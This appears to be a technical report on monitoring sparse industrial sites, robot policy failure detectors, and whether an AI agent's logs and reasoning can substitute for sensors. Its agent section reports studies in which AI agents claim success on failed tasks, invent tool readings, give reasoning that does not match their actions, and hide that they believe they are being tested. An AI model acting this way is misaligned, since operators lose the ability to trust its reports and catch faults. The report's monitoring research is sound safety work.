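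Resetting a detector's threshold sometimes works better than updating the whole detector. Shi and colleagues reset only NSIBF's threshold, using the previous 12 hours of scores. NSIBF then flagged 3.3% of normal SWaT readings and 71.1% of attack readings, with fewer false alarms and more detections than after a full update. A more accurate model of normal operation doesn't guarantee better detection. On HAI, extra training cut GDN's prediction error by 27%, but its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 67% to 50% when the researchers recalculated the normal residuals for the new model. Recall rose to 72% when they kept the old residuals.

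The results also make the selective policy look better than it would in daily use, because the check used each whole recording, including readings an operator would not have had yet. In another trial, on short runs of a distillation plant, the check recommended updates for 17 recordings. Results improved for five of them and worsened for eight.

### Faults in the training data

Detectors that learn only from normal data need someone to check that the data are normal. Ozbek and colleagues added unlabelled attack readings to the SWaT data used to train 11 detectors. Adding readings equal to 1% of the training data cut the F1 scores of four detectors from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.44. Three of these compare a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, so a few attack readings there can make a similar attack look normal. The fourth was a neural network that had scored highest on clean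 data.

Simpler methods that summarise the data as a whole were much more stable. PCA and three others lost at most 0.068, even when the added readings equalled 10% of the training data. But stability alone isn't enough, since isolation forest, one of these methods, lost nothing but had missed 42% of attack readings from the start.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger from an old, unrelated fault, because the added readings came from the same attacks as some of the test readings, and some may have been taken only seconds apart. But the same fault can recur at a real site. A detector trained on data from the months before the Buncefield accident, when the gauge stuck repeatedly, might have learned that a constant level during a delivery was normal.

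### From test beds to working plants

Good results on a simulator don't show how many faults a detector will catch in a plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on data from a simulated chemical process and a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. He altered both sets of data in the same ways, for example by making a sensor drift or replaying old readings, and allowed each detector to flag 0.1% of normal data. On the simulator, the classical statistical methods had perfect detection rates for six of seven moderate disturbances. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real facility's data, and neural networks did worst. The detectors' rankings were more consistent between the two than their detection rates, so a simulator may still help an engineer choose a detector.

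Planned changes can cause false alarms. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) reports that many detectors raised the same false alarms on nuclear plant data, and two of those alarms coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns. The detectors rarely caught isolated anomalies. The paper recommends combining detectors, which can filter out mistakes that only one of them makes. However, agreement among detectors shows only that something unusual is happening.

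### Fewer sensors and slower readings

SWaT records 51 variables every second, or about 4.4 million values a day, while the example tank sends 288. Researchers often thin SWaT and WADI to one reading every ten seconds, which is still 30 times as often as the tank sends one. The data are also nearly complete. According to Uray and colleagues, less than 0.05% of WADI's values are missing.

Sparse sites produce less data and have fewer sensors to compare. Much of a detector's power comes from relationships between sensors, and a single gauge's readings can't be checked against another's. Many detectors also expect a fixed set of inputs. *SMKC* (2026) notes that popular ones such as USAD and TranAD are not designed for a set of sensors that changes over time.

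A few studies have deliberately removed or delayed data. Uray and colleagues report that existing detectors became much less accurate when data were very sparse. Their method, which treats time as continuous and doesn't need missing values filled in, lost less than a tenth as much accuracy as the best existing detector. *Don't Just Impute, Detect* (2026) removed 10% to 50% of readings in continuous blocks and reports that standard ways of filling gaps fail completely above 30%. Its data came from computer servers and spacecraft, not industrial plants. Even a well-filled gap can hide a fault, as with the hotel controller's memory.

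In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) trained a model on normal data and applied CUSUM to its errors. They then delayed the model's inputs by ten time steps and removed some of them. Besides SWaT and HAI, they used BATADAL, a simulated water network with hourly readings.

| Data set | Inputs | Attacks detected | Average delay | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
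| SWaT | Complete | 35 of 35 | 22 steps | 1.38% |
| SWaT | Delayed or missing | 35 of 35 | 26 steps | 1.65% |
| HAI | Complete | 48 of 50 | 28 steps | 0.48% |
| HAI | Delayed or missing | 49 of 50 | 44 steps | 1.67% |
| BATADAL | Complete | 2 of 5 | 10 steps | 0.50% |
| BATADAL | Delayed or missing | 4 of 5 | 12 steps | 1.67% |

Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that poorer data can make attacks easier to see. Some of the extra detections may also have been luck, because one alarm anywhere in an attack counted as a detection and the false-alarm rate on BATADAL more than tripled. The test was also easier than a real communication failure, because only the model's inputs were late or missing. The detector still compared the predictions with complete, current measurements, which a remote site with a bad link wouldn't have.

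BATADAL is the closest of these data sets to the example tank. *PIA* (2026) describes its 43 signals, including seven tank levels, and its attacks, which last 24 to 110 hours. Attacks that long give a detector plenty of time even with hourly data, but a delay of ten steps is ten hours, which is far too long for the example tank.

### How many alarms would be real?

Because real events are rare, most of the tank's alarms were already false at the 0.1% false-alarm rate considered earlier. A detector that flags 1% of safe readings raises

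288 × 0.01 = 2.9 false alarms a day, or about 1,050 a year.

If the tank has one real event a year and the detector always catches it, only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If normal behaviour changed as much as it did for four of the detectors on SWaT, the same threshold would produce about 230 false alarms a day. A later section discusses how so many alarms affect operators.

Requiring two flagged readings in a row would reduce false alarms to about ten a year if they were independent. But when normal behaviour changes, the detector may flag several safe readings in a row, so a second flag adds little evidence of a real problem.

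A stricter threshold is hard to set at a sparse site. To limit false alarms to one a year, the detector can flag only one in about 105,000 safe readings. Collecting that many readings from the tank takes a full year, and the tank's normal behaviour may change during that time. Even then, the threshold would depend on the most extreme reading of the year. A dense test bed can supply 105,000 readings in little more than a day, although one day's data can't show how the plant's behaviour changes with the seasons.

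The fixed alarm at 8 metres avoids most of this difficulty. If the tank normally stays below 7.5 metres, ordinary noise would have to produce an error of at least ten standard deviations to cause a false alarm. The owner should therefore rely on that alarm and the float switch for overflow, and use an anomaly detector for slow problems such as a drifting gauge. For these, a technician can review a week's unusual readings together instead of responding to each one.

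## How well do monitors detect failures of robots run by learned policies?

No single sensor measures whether a robot that handles objects is failing at its task, so the robot has no equivalent of the tank's 8-metre alarm. Many of these robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements. Robotics researchers call a learned controller like this a policy. The policy usually predicts a short sequence of movements, and the robot carries out the first few before the policy uses new camera images to predict another sequence. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) used a policy called π0 that predicts 50 movements at a time, and the robot carried out five before each new prediction.

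Most monitors for these robots try to predict whether a run will fail, meaning that the robot won't complete its task. This differs from predicting danger, because a robot can knock over a glass and still complete its task of putting a bowl on a plate, or fail harmlessly by standing still until its time runs out.

### What the monitors measure

| What the monitor checks | Sign of failure | Failures it tends to miss |
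|---|---|---|
| Consistency of successive actions | The new plan contradicts the previous one | A robot that steadily does the wrong thing |
| Disagreement among sampled actions | The policy gives different plans when it runs several times on the same images | A confident mistake |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Images unlike those in the training data | Slips and dropped objects in a familiar scene |
| Internal activity | The policy's internal values resemble those of failed runs, or differ from those of successful ones | Kinds of failure that its training runs didn't include |
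| Video | A second model judges that the task isn't progressing | Sudden errors, and contact that the camera can't show clearly |

The first check compares successive plans where they overlap. If a robot predicts that its gripper will soon be to the left of a cup, and a moment later predicts that it will be on the right, something may be wrong. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) measure the average gap between the two predictions and divide it by how far the robot plans to move, because a mismatch of a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. A robot sometimes changes its plan for a good reason, so they smooth the score by giving each new value a weight of one tenth. They combine this check with a second, the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's internal values and those it produced on its training data. The two checks together add only 1% to 2% to the computing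 time. On six real tasks, with about 80 runs each, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect monitor, ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. The method can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

Sampling several plans takes longer than sampling one. Seligmann and colleagues found that rival methods with 32 samples per step were too slow to run in real time. Disagreement between plans can also be harmless, for example when a robot could pass an obstacle on either side.

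Unfamiliar images are also weak evidence that a robot is failing. *EqC* (2026) points out that a good policy may succeed in an unfamiliar scene, while runs in a familiar scene often fail because an object slips or small errors build up. A monitor that reacts to unfamiliar images therefore interrupts some robots that are doing well.

Monitors of a policy's internal activity often learn from runs that people have labelled only as successes or failures. According to Ma and colleagues, this trains the monitor to treat all of a failed run as failure, including the early part when the robot was still behaving normally, so the alarm may come too early or too late. They ask people to mark when the run went wrong, but only for the runs where the monitor's predictions are least certain.

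A second model that analyzes video can detect that a robot is steadily doing the wrong task. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) combines such a model with a check on whether the robot's actions are consistent. On a real robot that pushed a chair, the combination detected all 10 failed runs and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The video model averaged 14 seconds per answer, so the faster consistency check had to catch sudden errors. Agia first published these experiments in 2024, and a current model might answer sooner.

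### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Failures are expensive to collect, so many researchers set the alarm threshold from successful runs alone, with a method called conformal calibration. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, recorded 19 successful runs of each task and noted the highest score in each. For N runs and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank

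(N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 successful runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold is the highest score from any of those runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19. This holds for any kind of score. The false-alarm rate here is the share of successful runs with at least one alarm, not the share of safe readings that trigger one.

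The guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the researchers might have recorded. The chance that their threshold gives a rate above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches. A monitor that gave random scores would meet the 5% target and miss about 95% of failures.

The promise also depends on conditions staying the same, as in the earlier example of the camera in fog. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that it may not hold in use if the environment changes, operators differ, hardware wears or sensors drift. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that new conditions can also make the robot work faster or slower. A monitor whose threshold varies over a run may then apply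 the threshold for one stage of the task to another.

One remedy is to calibrate on deliberately varied runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to the runs used for training and calibration. On a real robot running π0, this raised the monitor's average F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. However, more than half of the test runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.73. With a second policy, the improved monitor scored 0.81, above the 0.77 from flagging every run. Rajaprakash and colleagues say their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

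### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Even an accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late or if the response does more harm than the failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RESCUE* with two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks. They recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every 8 or 10 steps. They restarted the simulation from these saved states 128,340 times to see what would have happened next.

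In some restarts the policy continued straight away, and in others the robot first followed a fixed recovery script in which it froze, put down anything it seemed to be holding, moved its arm back and waited. A failed run counts as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from at least one saved state was 50% or more.

| Policy and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
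|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, some noise added to its movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable if the robot could choose either option, up from 14 when it could only continue. In the other 32, neither response could have saved the run, however early the alarm came. In the last two rows, the script reduced the number of recoverable runs. The script takes 20 or 30 of the 220 steps allowed and may release an object the robot was holding correctly, so it can spoil a run that would have recovered by itself.

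The other possible response is to stop the run, reset the scene and start again. This saves time if the run was going to fail and wastes it otherwise. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate at which the two effects cancel out:

break-even rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × d × c × (T − t) ÷ (R + C).

p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor catches, and c is the cost of one step. A failed run would end at step T without an alarm, and the alarm stops it at step t. R is the cost of a reset minus the cost of the steps the interrupted run no longer has to take. C is the average cost of completing a task without a monitor, and it is included because an interrupted robot has to start again. The break-even rate is the time saved on each failure, multiplied by the number of failures per success, divided by the cost of one needless stop.

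The study counts all costs in resets and assumes that a typical successful run costs a tenth of one. For OpenVLA-OFT in altered scenes, 13.7% of runs failed. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the gripper had barely moved for a while caught 87.9% of the failures, at step 133 on average. The break-even rate is

0.159 × 0.879 × 0.00103 × (220 − 133) ÷ (0.944 + 0.297) = 1.0%.

The monitor actually interrupted 7.25% of successful runs, and acting on its alarms raised the average cost of a completed task by 28%.

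Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would help only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT, the limit is this low because a needless stop loses more than five times what a perfectly timed catch gains, and successful runs are about six times as common as failed ones. The limit falls as robots fail less often. If only 1% of runs failed and the other figures stayed the same, even a perfect detector would have to keep its false-alarm rate below about 0.2%.

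In altered scenes, none of the four kinds of monitor in the study did clearly better than leaving the robots alone. One monitor used the policy's internal activity, with a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms, but its false alarm rate averaged 26.5% on new runs. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm. Monitors were more useful for policies that failed more often. In the tests with noisy movements, the monitor of internal activity reduced costs in three of six cases, with the largest reduction where 34% of runs failed.

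### Why good scores can mislead

Most of these monitors would have passed if judged by the usual measures. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, results on those measures were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, but the comparison of costs was favourable in none of the 15.

Part of the reason is that every failed run in the study lasted the full 220 steps, while a typical success took about 100. Counting steps could therefore separate failures from successes perfectly after the runs ended, with an AUC of 1. The monitor that watched for a lack of movement had an AUC of 0.979 over whole runs. When the researchers scored it only on the early part of each run, to remove run length as a clue, its AUC fell to 0.637, not far above guessing. The lower figure is the relevant one for an operator, who needs the alarm in that early part.

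### Counting injuries instead of resets

RESCUE's low limits apply to a robot whose failures only waste time. A robot that can break things or injure people may justify far more false alarms. Suppose that one uncaught failure in 1,000 causes damage equivalent to 1,000 resets, and that stopping the robot would prevent it. Catching a failure then saves the equivalent of one more reset on average. Including this damage in C raises the simple monitor's break-even rate from 1% to about 11%, which is above its 7.25% false-alarm rate, so the monitor becomes worth using.

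This holds only if the alarm comes before the damage, which is doubtful for a monitor that reacts on average at step 133 of 220. A sudden stop can also be dangerous, for example if an arm is holding something heavy above a person. The simulation could not test this because in every failure the robot simply ran out of time. Real hardware adds damage, delays and more complicated contact. The study is strong evidence that designers must evaluate an alarm together with the response to it, but its 2% to 3% figure is not a general limit for dangerous machines.

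### Results on real robots

Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on the research version of the da Vinci, a common surgical robot. The monitor learns how the camera view should change after each command and raises an alarm when it doesn't change that way. On two real tasks with artificial tissue, the version that used the robot's wrist camera caught 76 of 80 failures and raised no false alarms in 40 successful runs. But 40 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 7%, more than twice the maximum allowable for RESCUE's perfect detector. Across these and two simulated tasks, the monitor caught 99% of the failures the researchers deliberately caused, for example by opening the gripper, but 88% of those the policy produced by itself. The 88% figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

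On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That may be soon enough to save a task, but an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second covers about 25 centimetres in that time. A robot near people therefore needs limits on speed and force that don't depend on the monitor.

Other monitors have lost much of their accuracy outside simulation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks the internal activity of π0.5. The monitor's AUC was 0.991 in simulation but between 0.60 and 0.84 on a real arm, depending on the task and the version of the monitor. In a task with a pot and a stove, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to short recordings, since an operator stopped each failing run after about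 two seconds. A careful operator at a real site would do the same, so monitors trained on data from such sites may have the same problem.

Monitors are also less accurate on long tasks. In simulations reported in *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), balanced accuracy fell from 0.94 on tasks of about 250 steps to 0.78 on household tasks of about 8,500 steps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm, and guessing would give 0.5. A long run gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, and an early mistake may not show until much later.

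### Few cameras, blocked views and slow images

A camera's position can matter more than the number of cameras. Across Huang and colleagues' four tasks, the monitor caught 95.6% of failures with the wrist camera and 46.2% with a fixed camera viewing the whole workspace. Using both cameras and raising an alarm when either one's score was too high caught only slightly more, 96.2%. The wrist camera shows where the tool touches the object, which is where most of these failures begin.

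Some blocked views are easy to detect. When Huang and colleagues covered the simulated images with drops of blood, their monitor detected the problem in all 40 runs, in less than a tenth of a second. A frozen image is harder to detect because it looks normal. Their monitor caught 9 of 10 freezes with the wrist camera. None of the alternatives they tested caught more than 3, and a second model that checked the video caught none. They suggest that a dedicated check may be enough for this fault. Such a check could look for exact repeats, as with the tank's frozen gauge.

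In simulations reported in *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026), a policy with a frozen wrist camera at first gave almost the same commands as one with a working camera, so a monitor that watches only the actions would detect little wrong at that stage. After 50 steps, the directions of the policy's movements had almost nothing in common with the normal ones. With one policy, a joint exceeded its speed limit in 82% of runs with a frozen wrist camera, but in only 3% of runs with a black image. Repeating the last image to cover a gap in the video may therefore be worse than showing a black one, although black images from the wrist camera caused more dropped objects.

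Suh and colleagues also ran 10 trials of each fault on a real arm that put a block in a bowl.

| Camera fault | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 |
| Fixed camera black | 9 of 10 |
| Fixed camera frozen | 5 of 10 |
| Wrist camera black or frozen | 0 of 10 for each |

In two of the nine successes with a black image, the robot touched something it shouldn't have. A monitor trained on task success would learn to classify those runs as good.

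Low frame rates delay detection and can disable some checks. Huang and colleagues' monitor uses eight images at a time, which span 0.7 seconds at the real robot's 10 images per second. If a poor link delivered one image per second, eight images would span 7 seconds, and the monitor would need retraining because much more changes between images. A robot that receives images less often may also have to finish each planned sequence of actions before it can make another. Seligmann and colleagues' consistency check would then not work, because it compares overlapping plans. A remote robot should therefore run its monitor on board, where every image is available.

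## Can the AI agent's own logs and explanations replace missing sensors?

An AI agent's logs and explanations are plentiful and cost almost nothing to produce, and they can show what the agent tried to do and sometimes why. They are much weaker evidence about the machine, because the agent's information about the machine comes from the same few sensors.

### Four records

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
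|---|---|---|
| Commands sent | What the agent ordered, and when | That the equipment obeyed |
| Inputs received | What data the agent had when it acted | That the data were correct |
| The agent's account of what it did | What the agent reported | That it did those things, or that they worked |
| Stated reasoning | What reasons the model wrote down | That those reasons determined its commands |

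Usually only agents built on language models produce the last two. A reinforcement-learning controller typically outputs numbers, such as valve positions, with no explanation.

The first two records are trustworthy only if the agent doesn't write them. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes an agent that ran into login errors while returning a purchase, invented the results of its actions and reported success. At the tank, the controller that passes commands to the pump should keep the command log, and it should store each gauge reading before any program fills in missing ones. EU law requires companies to keep some logs for a set time, but this doesn't make the logs accurate.

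Like the valve lamp at Three Mile Island, even a perfect command log shows only what was commanded. Adding feedback about each movement still doesn't confirm that the task succeeded. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) points out that a robot's gripper can reach its commanded position and close correctly without holding the object. In an example from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a robot failed to grasp a bowl and carried its empty gripper on towards the plate, and a log of that run could show every movement as completed.

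### "Pump stopped" while the water rises

Suppose the tank's level is 7.40 metres at 2 p.m. The pump is delivering 0.08 cubic metres per second and consumers are drawing 0.03. The agent orders the pump to stop, and its log shows "pump stopped".

| Time | Gauge reading | Expected level if the pump has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 7.40 m | 7.40 m |
| 2:05 | 7.70 m | 7.22 m |
| 2:10 | 8.00 m | 7.04 m |
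| 2:15 | 8.30 m | 6.86 m |

If the pump is off and no other water is entering, even zero demand would only keep the level constant, so a drop in demand would not explain the first mismatch, even if the agent gave that as the reason. The rise of 0.30 metres is more than four times the uncertainty in the difference between two readings, so by 2:05 the monitor has good evidence that something is wrong. If the gauge is right, the tank will overflow at about 2:43.

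At least three faults fit these readings.

| Fault | Agent's log | Level gauge | Pump motor's current | Float switch at 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A welded contact keeps the pump running | "Pump stopped" | Rising | Normal | Trips |
| The pump is off, but water is entering another way | "Pump stopped" | Rising | None | Trips |
| The pump is off, and the gauge is drifting upwards | "Pump stopped" | Rising | None | Does not trip |

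The log and the gauge look the same in all three cases, so analyzing them further would not identify the fault. A current sensor clamped around the motor's cable can show within seconds whether the pump has stopped, provided it measures the cable itself and doesn't repeat the controller's output. If the pump is off, the float switch shows whether the tank is really filling.

The monitor should cut the pump's power through a separate contactor at 2:05 without waiting for a diagnosis, since this does no harm if the pump is already off. If water is entering another way, somebody has to find and close the source.

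### When the agent and the gauge share a fault

If a tank's level gauge freezes at 6 metres, an agent that relies on it will report a level of about 6 metres and send commands that suit that level. The reading, the report and the commands all agree, but they amount to one piece of evidence because the report and the commands both depend on the reading. Suppose the gauge is wrong one day in 100. A monitor that treated the agent's report as an independent check with the same error rate would put the chance that both are wrong at one in 10,000, when it is actually about one in 100.

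The command log does contain some information that the gauge doesn't. A monitor can start from the last trusted level, add the water that the pump should have delivered and subtract the usual demand. If this estimate of the net inflow is wrong by 0.01 cubic metres per second, the error in the level grows by

0.01 × 3,600 ÷ 50 = 0.72 metres per hour.

That would use up the 2 metres between the alarm level and the rim in less than three hours. The log can therefore cover a short gap in the readings, or reveal that a gauge has frozen while the tank should be filling. But the method assumes that the pump carries out the agent's commands. If the pump keeps delivering 0.08 cubic metres per second after a stop command, the error in the estimated level grows by almost 6 metres per hour.

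Checking whether an AI's outputs are consistent with one another has a similar limit. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a simulated car whose neural network detected pedestrians. The monitor read the network's labels and confidence scores, and required it to detect any nearby pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or blocked views, the network broke this rule 31 times without signalling a problem, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In the other two, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor could detect uncertain outputs, but it couldn't distinguish a confident mistake from a correct label. A separate sensor that registers any obstacle, whatever its label, might have caught both failures.

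### How often do agents report work they did not do?

The most relevant evidence comes from *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which connected two AI agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, to robot arms. The agents were given 30 tasks, from solving the Tower of Hanoi to inserting a graphics card. They could look through the cameras at any time and had to decide for themselves when a task was complete. A separate program scored the physical result, but the agents did not see the score. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%, mostly without taking a fresh look at the scene.

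In the terms of the safety standards, an agent's report used as a self-test would have a diagnostic coverage of at most 18% to 29%. The true figure is probably lower, because in some of the remaining attempts the agent may have run out of time or turns without recognising the failure. Such reports could still look reliable in daily use. If one order in 1,000 fails and the agent reports 80% of those failures as successes, more than 99.9% of its success reports will be correct, but the owner will miss most of the failures that a monitor is meant to catch.

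*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured the same problem in office tasks by comparing agents' claims with the final state of a database. The customer-service results cover eight model families. The results for personal apps, such as email and payments, come from older models and include only failed runs in which the agent explicitly recorded success or failure.

| Tasks | Failed runs | Share that the agent reported as successes |
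|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 393 | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom customer service | 442 | 3% |
| Personal apps | 1,879 | 75.8% |

In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer could check the result independently of the agent. Advani suggests that this check may explain the much lower figure, but says that establishing the cause requires tests in more settings. A plant's owner can add a similar check with a sensor that the agent doesn't control.

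Asking a second AI model to read the record is a poor substitute for such a check. Advani tested five models as judges of the customer-service runs. Even when a judge had the full task specification, the AUC never exceeded 0.65, not far above guessing, because the judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple statistical classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83 on new tasks, but it had been trained on hundreds of labelled failures, which few plants have. Newer models may judge better, but they still couldn't detect a fault that leaves no trace in the record, such as a pump contact that has welded shut without any sensor showing it.

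A command log can disprove an agent's claims about its own actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and logged what they read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely reported a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The same comparison between log and report would expose an agent that reported stopping a pump but never sent the command.

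Agents can also invent readings. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a software tool failed to return a value, agents made one up, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the failure. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the agent's instructions cut dishonest answers to about a tenth as many. A remote site can easily apply both findings by sending the agent an explicit "no reading" when a gauge returns nothing and telling it how to report that.

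### Does stated reasoning match what the machine does?

Many language models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. Some driving models do this too, which lets researchers compare the written reasons with the path the car would take. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained six versions of such a model and tested them on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. An AI judge checked whether the description fitted the scene, whether the stated reason followed from the description, and whether the planned path matched the reason. Depending on the version, only 25% to 61% of cases passed all three checks. The version with the most accurate paths passed all three in 43% of cases. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the individual checks.

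Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards, such as a falling cyclist or a fire, into 66 scenes. The reasoning of Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model, responded to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its planned path responded in 15.4%. The reasoning and path both responded and matched each other in only 4.6% of cases, or about three scenes. In one scene, another model's reasoning called for slowing down, but its planned path sped up. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so these figures may exaggerate the problem on real roads.

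A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action is good evidence that something is wrong, but a match is much weaker evidence that the reasoning produced the action. Foutter and colleagues explain that a model can write a perfectly consistent explanation while computing its path without using it. For example, an agent could write that it is slowing the pump because demand is low when its command actually depends on the time of day, and on most days both would lead to the same command.

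A robot arm can make the wrong movements even when its plan is right. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found that in one test a model's written plans were correct for all of the familiar tasks, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. They had the model propose several sequences of movements, simulated each one, and ran the one whose outcome best matched the plan. This raised success on familiar tasks by 8%.

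A monitor at the tank could use written plans in a similar way by requiring the agent to predict the next reading. If the agent writes at 2:00 that the level will fall to 7.22 metres by 2:05, the reading of 7.70 metres contradicts the prediction. This lets the monitor test the agent's explanation, but the test still requires a sensor.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, partly because such models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Similarly, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude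 models at solving problems without written reasoning.

One response is to examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe these numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it, and other methods supported the finding. However, the training directly rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions.

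Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even a perfect reading of an agent's internal activity would show only what the agent believes, and it might believe that a pump has stopped when the pump is still running.

### What the records are good for

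The agent's records can give a warning before any sensor could. Suppose the water is at 5 metres and the agent writes a plan to run the pump at full power until the level reaches 10.5 metres, half a metre above the rim. A monitor that reads the plan can block it immediately, whereas the water would take at least 25 minutes to reach the 8-metre alarm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., 2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning for such warnings, but alongside other safety methods, because some misbehaviour will not appear in the reasoning. The 8-metre alarm should therefore stay on even when a plan looks safe.

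The records also help investigators tell the agent's mistakes from equipment faults. If the tank overflows while the motor is drawing current, the command log shows whether the agent ever ordered the pump to stop. If it did, investigators should examine the contactor and the link. If it didn't, the stored inputs show whether the agent was working from a frozen gauge, and its written reasoning may show whether it noticed that the readings had stopped changing.

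## What should a machine do when its data stop or its supervisor cannot be reached?

An AI agent that has lost its sensor readings can keep sending commands that may look normal. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how long the agent may continue and what takes over, and check whether that fallback can work without the missing data.

### Three sets of states

In runtime assurance, a monitor switches from an unverified controller to a verified fallback. The approach began with a design called Simplex, which Al-Eryani traces to the control engineers Seto and Sha. Engineers verify only the fallback and the switching rule, which are small enough to check. The design doesn't require anyone to understand the main controller, so later researchers extended it to neural networks.

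The switching rule depends on three sets of states, each inside the one before.

| Set | Meaning | In the example tank |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | No harm has occurred | Level below 10 m |
| Recoverable set | The fallback can still prevent harm | Level below 9.88 m, because stopping the pump takes a minute |
| Trigger set | The agent may stay in control | Level below 8 m |

A monitor that waits until the water reaches 10 metres acts too late. Even with instant detection, the pump would run for another minute and spill up to 6 cubic metres. If the monitor needs two readings at 5-minute intervals, the pump could run for 11 minutes and spill up to 66 cubic metres. The machine must still be in the recoverable set after the worst possible movement during the whole delay. The water can rise 1.32 metres in 11 minutes, so the trigger can't be higher than 8.68 metres. Setting it at 8 metres leaves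 0.68 metres for gauge errors and lost messages.

Some design choices reduce this margin in less obvious ways. A monitor that infers the state from three successive readings may identify only the state at the first reading, 10 minutes earlier. Raising the trigger to 8.5 metres to reduce false alarms leaves 4.2 fewer minutes to respond. Al-Eryani subtracts both effects from the same available time as the switching delay.

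The recoverable set also depends on what the fallback can do. If storm water could flow into the tank without the pump, the level would keep rising after the pump stopped, so the tank would also need an overflow drain.

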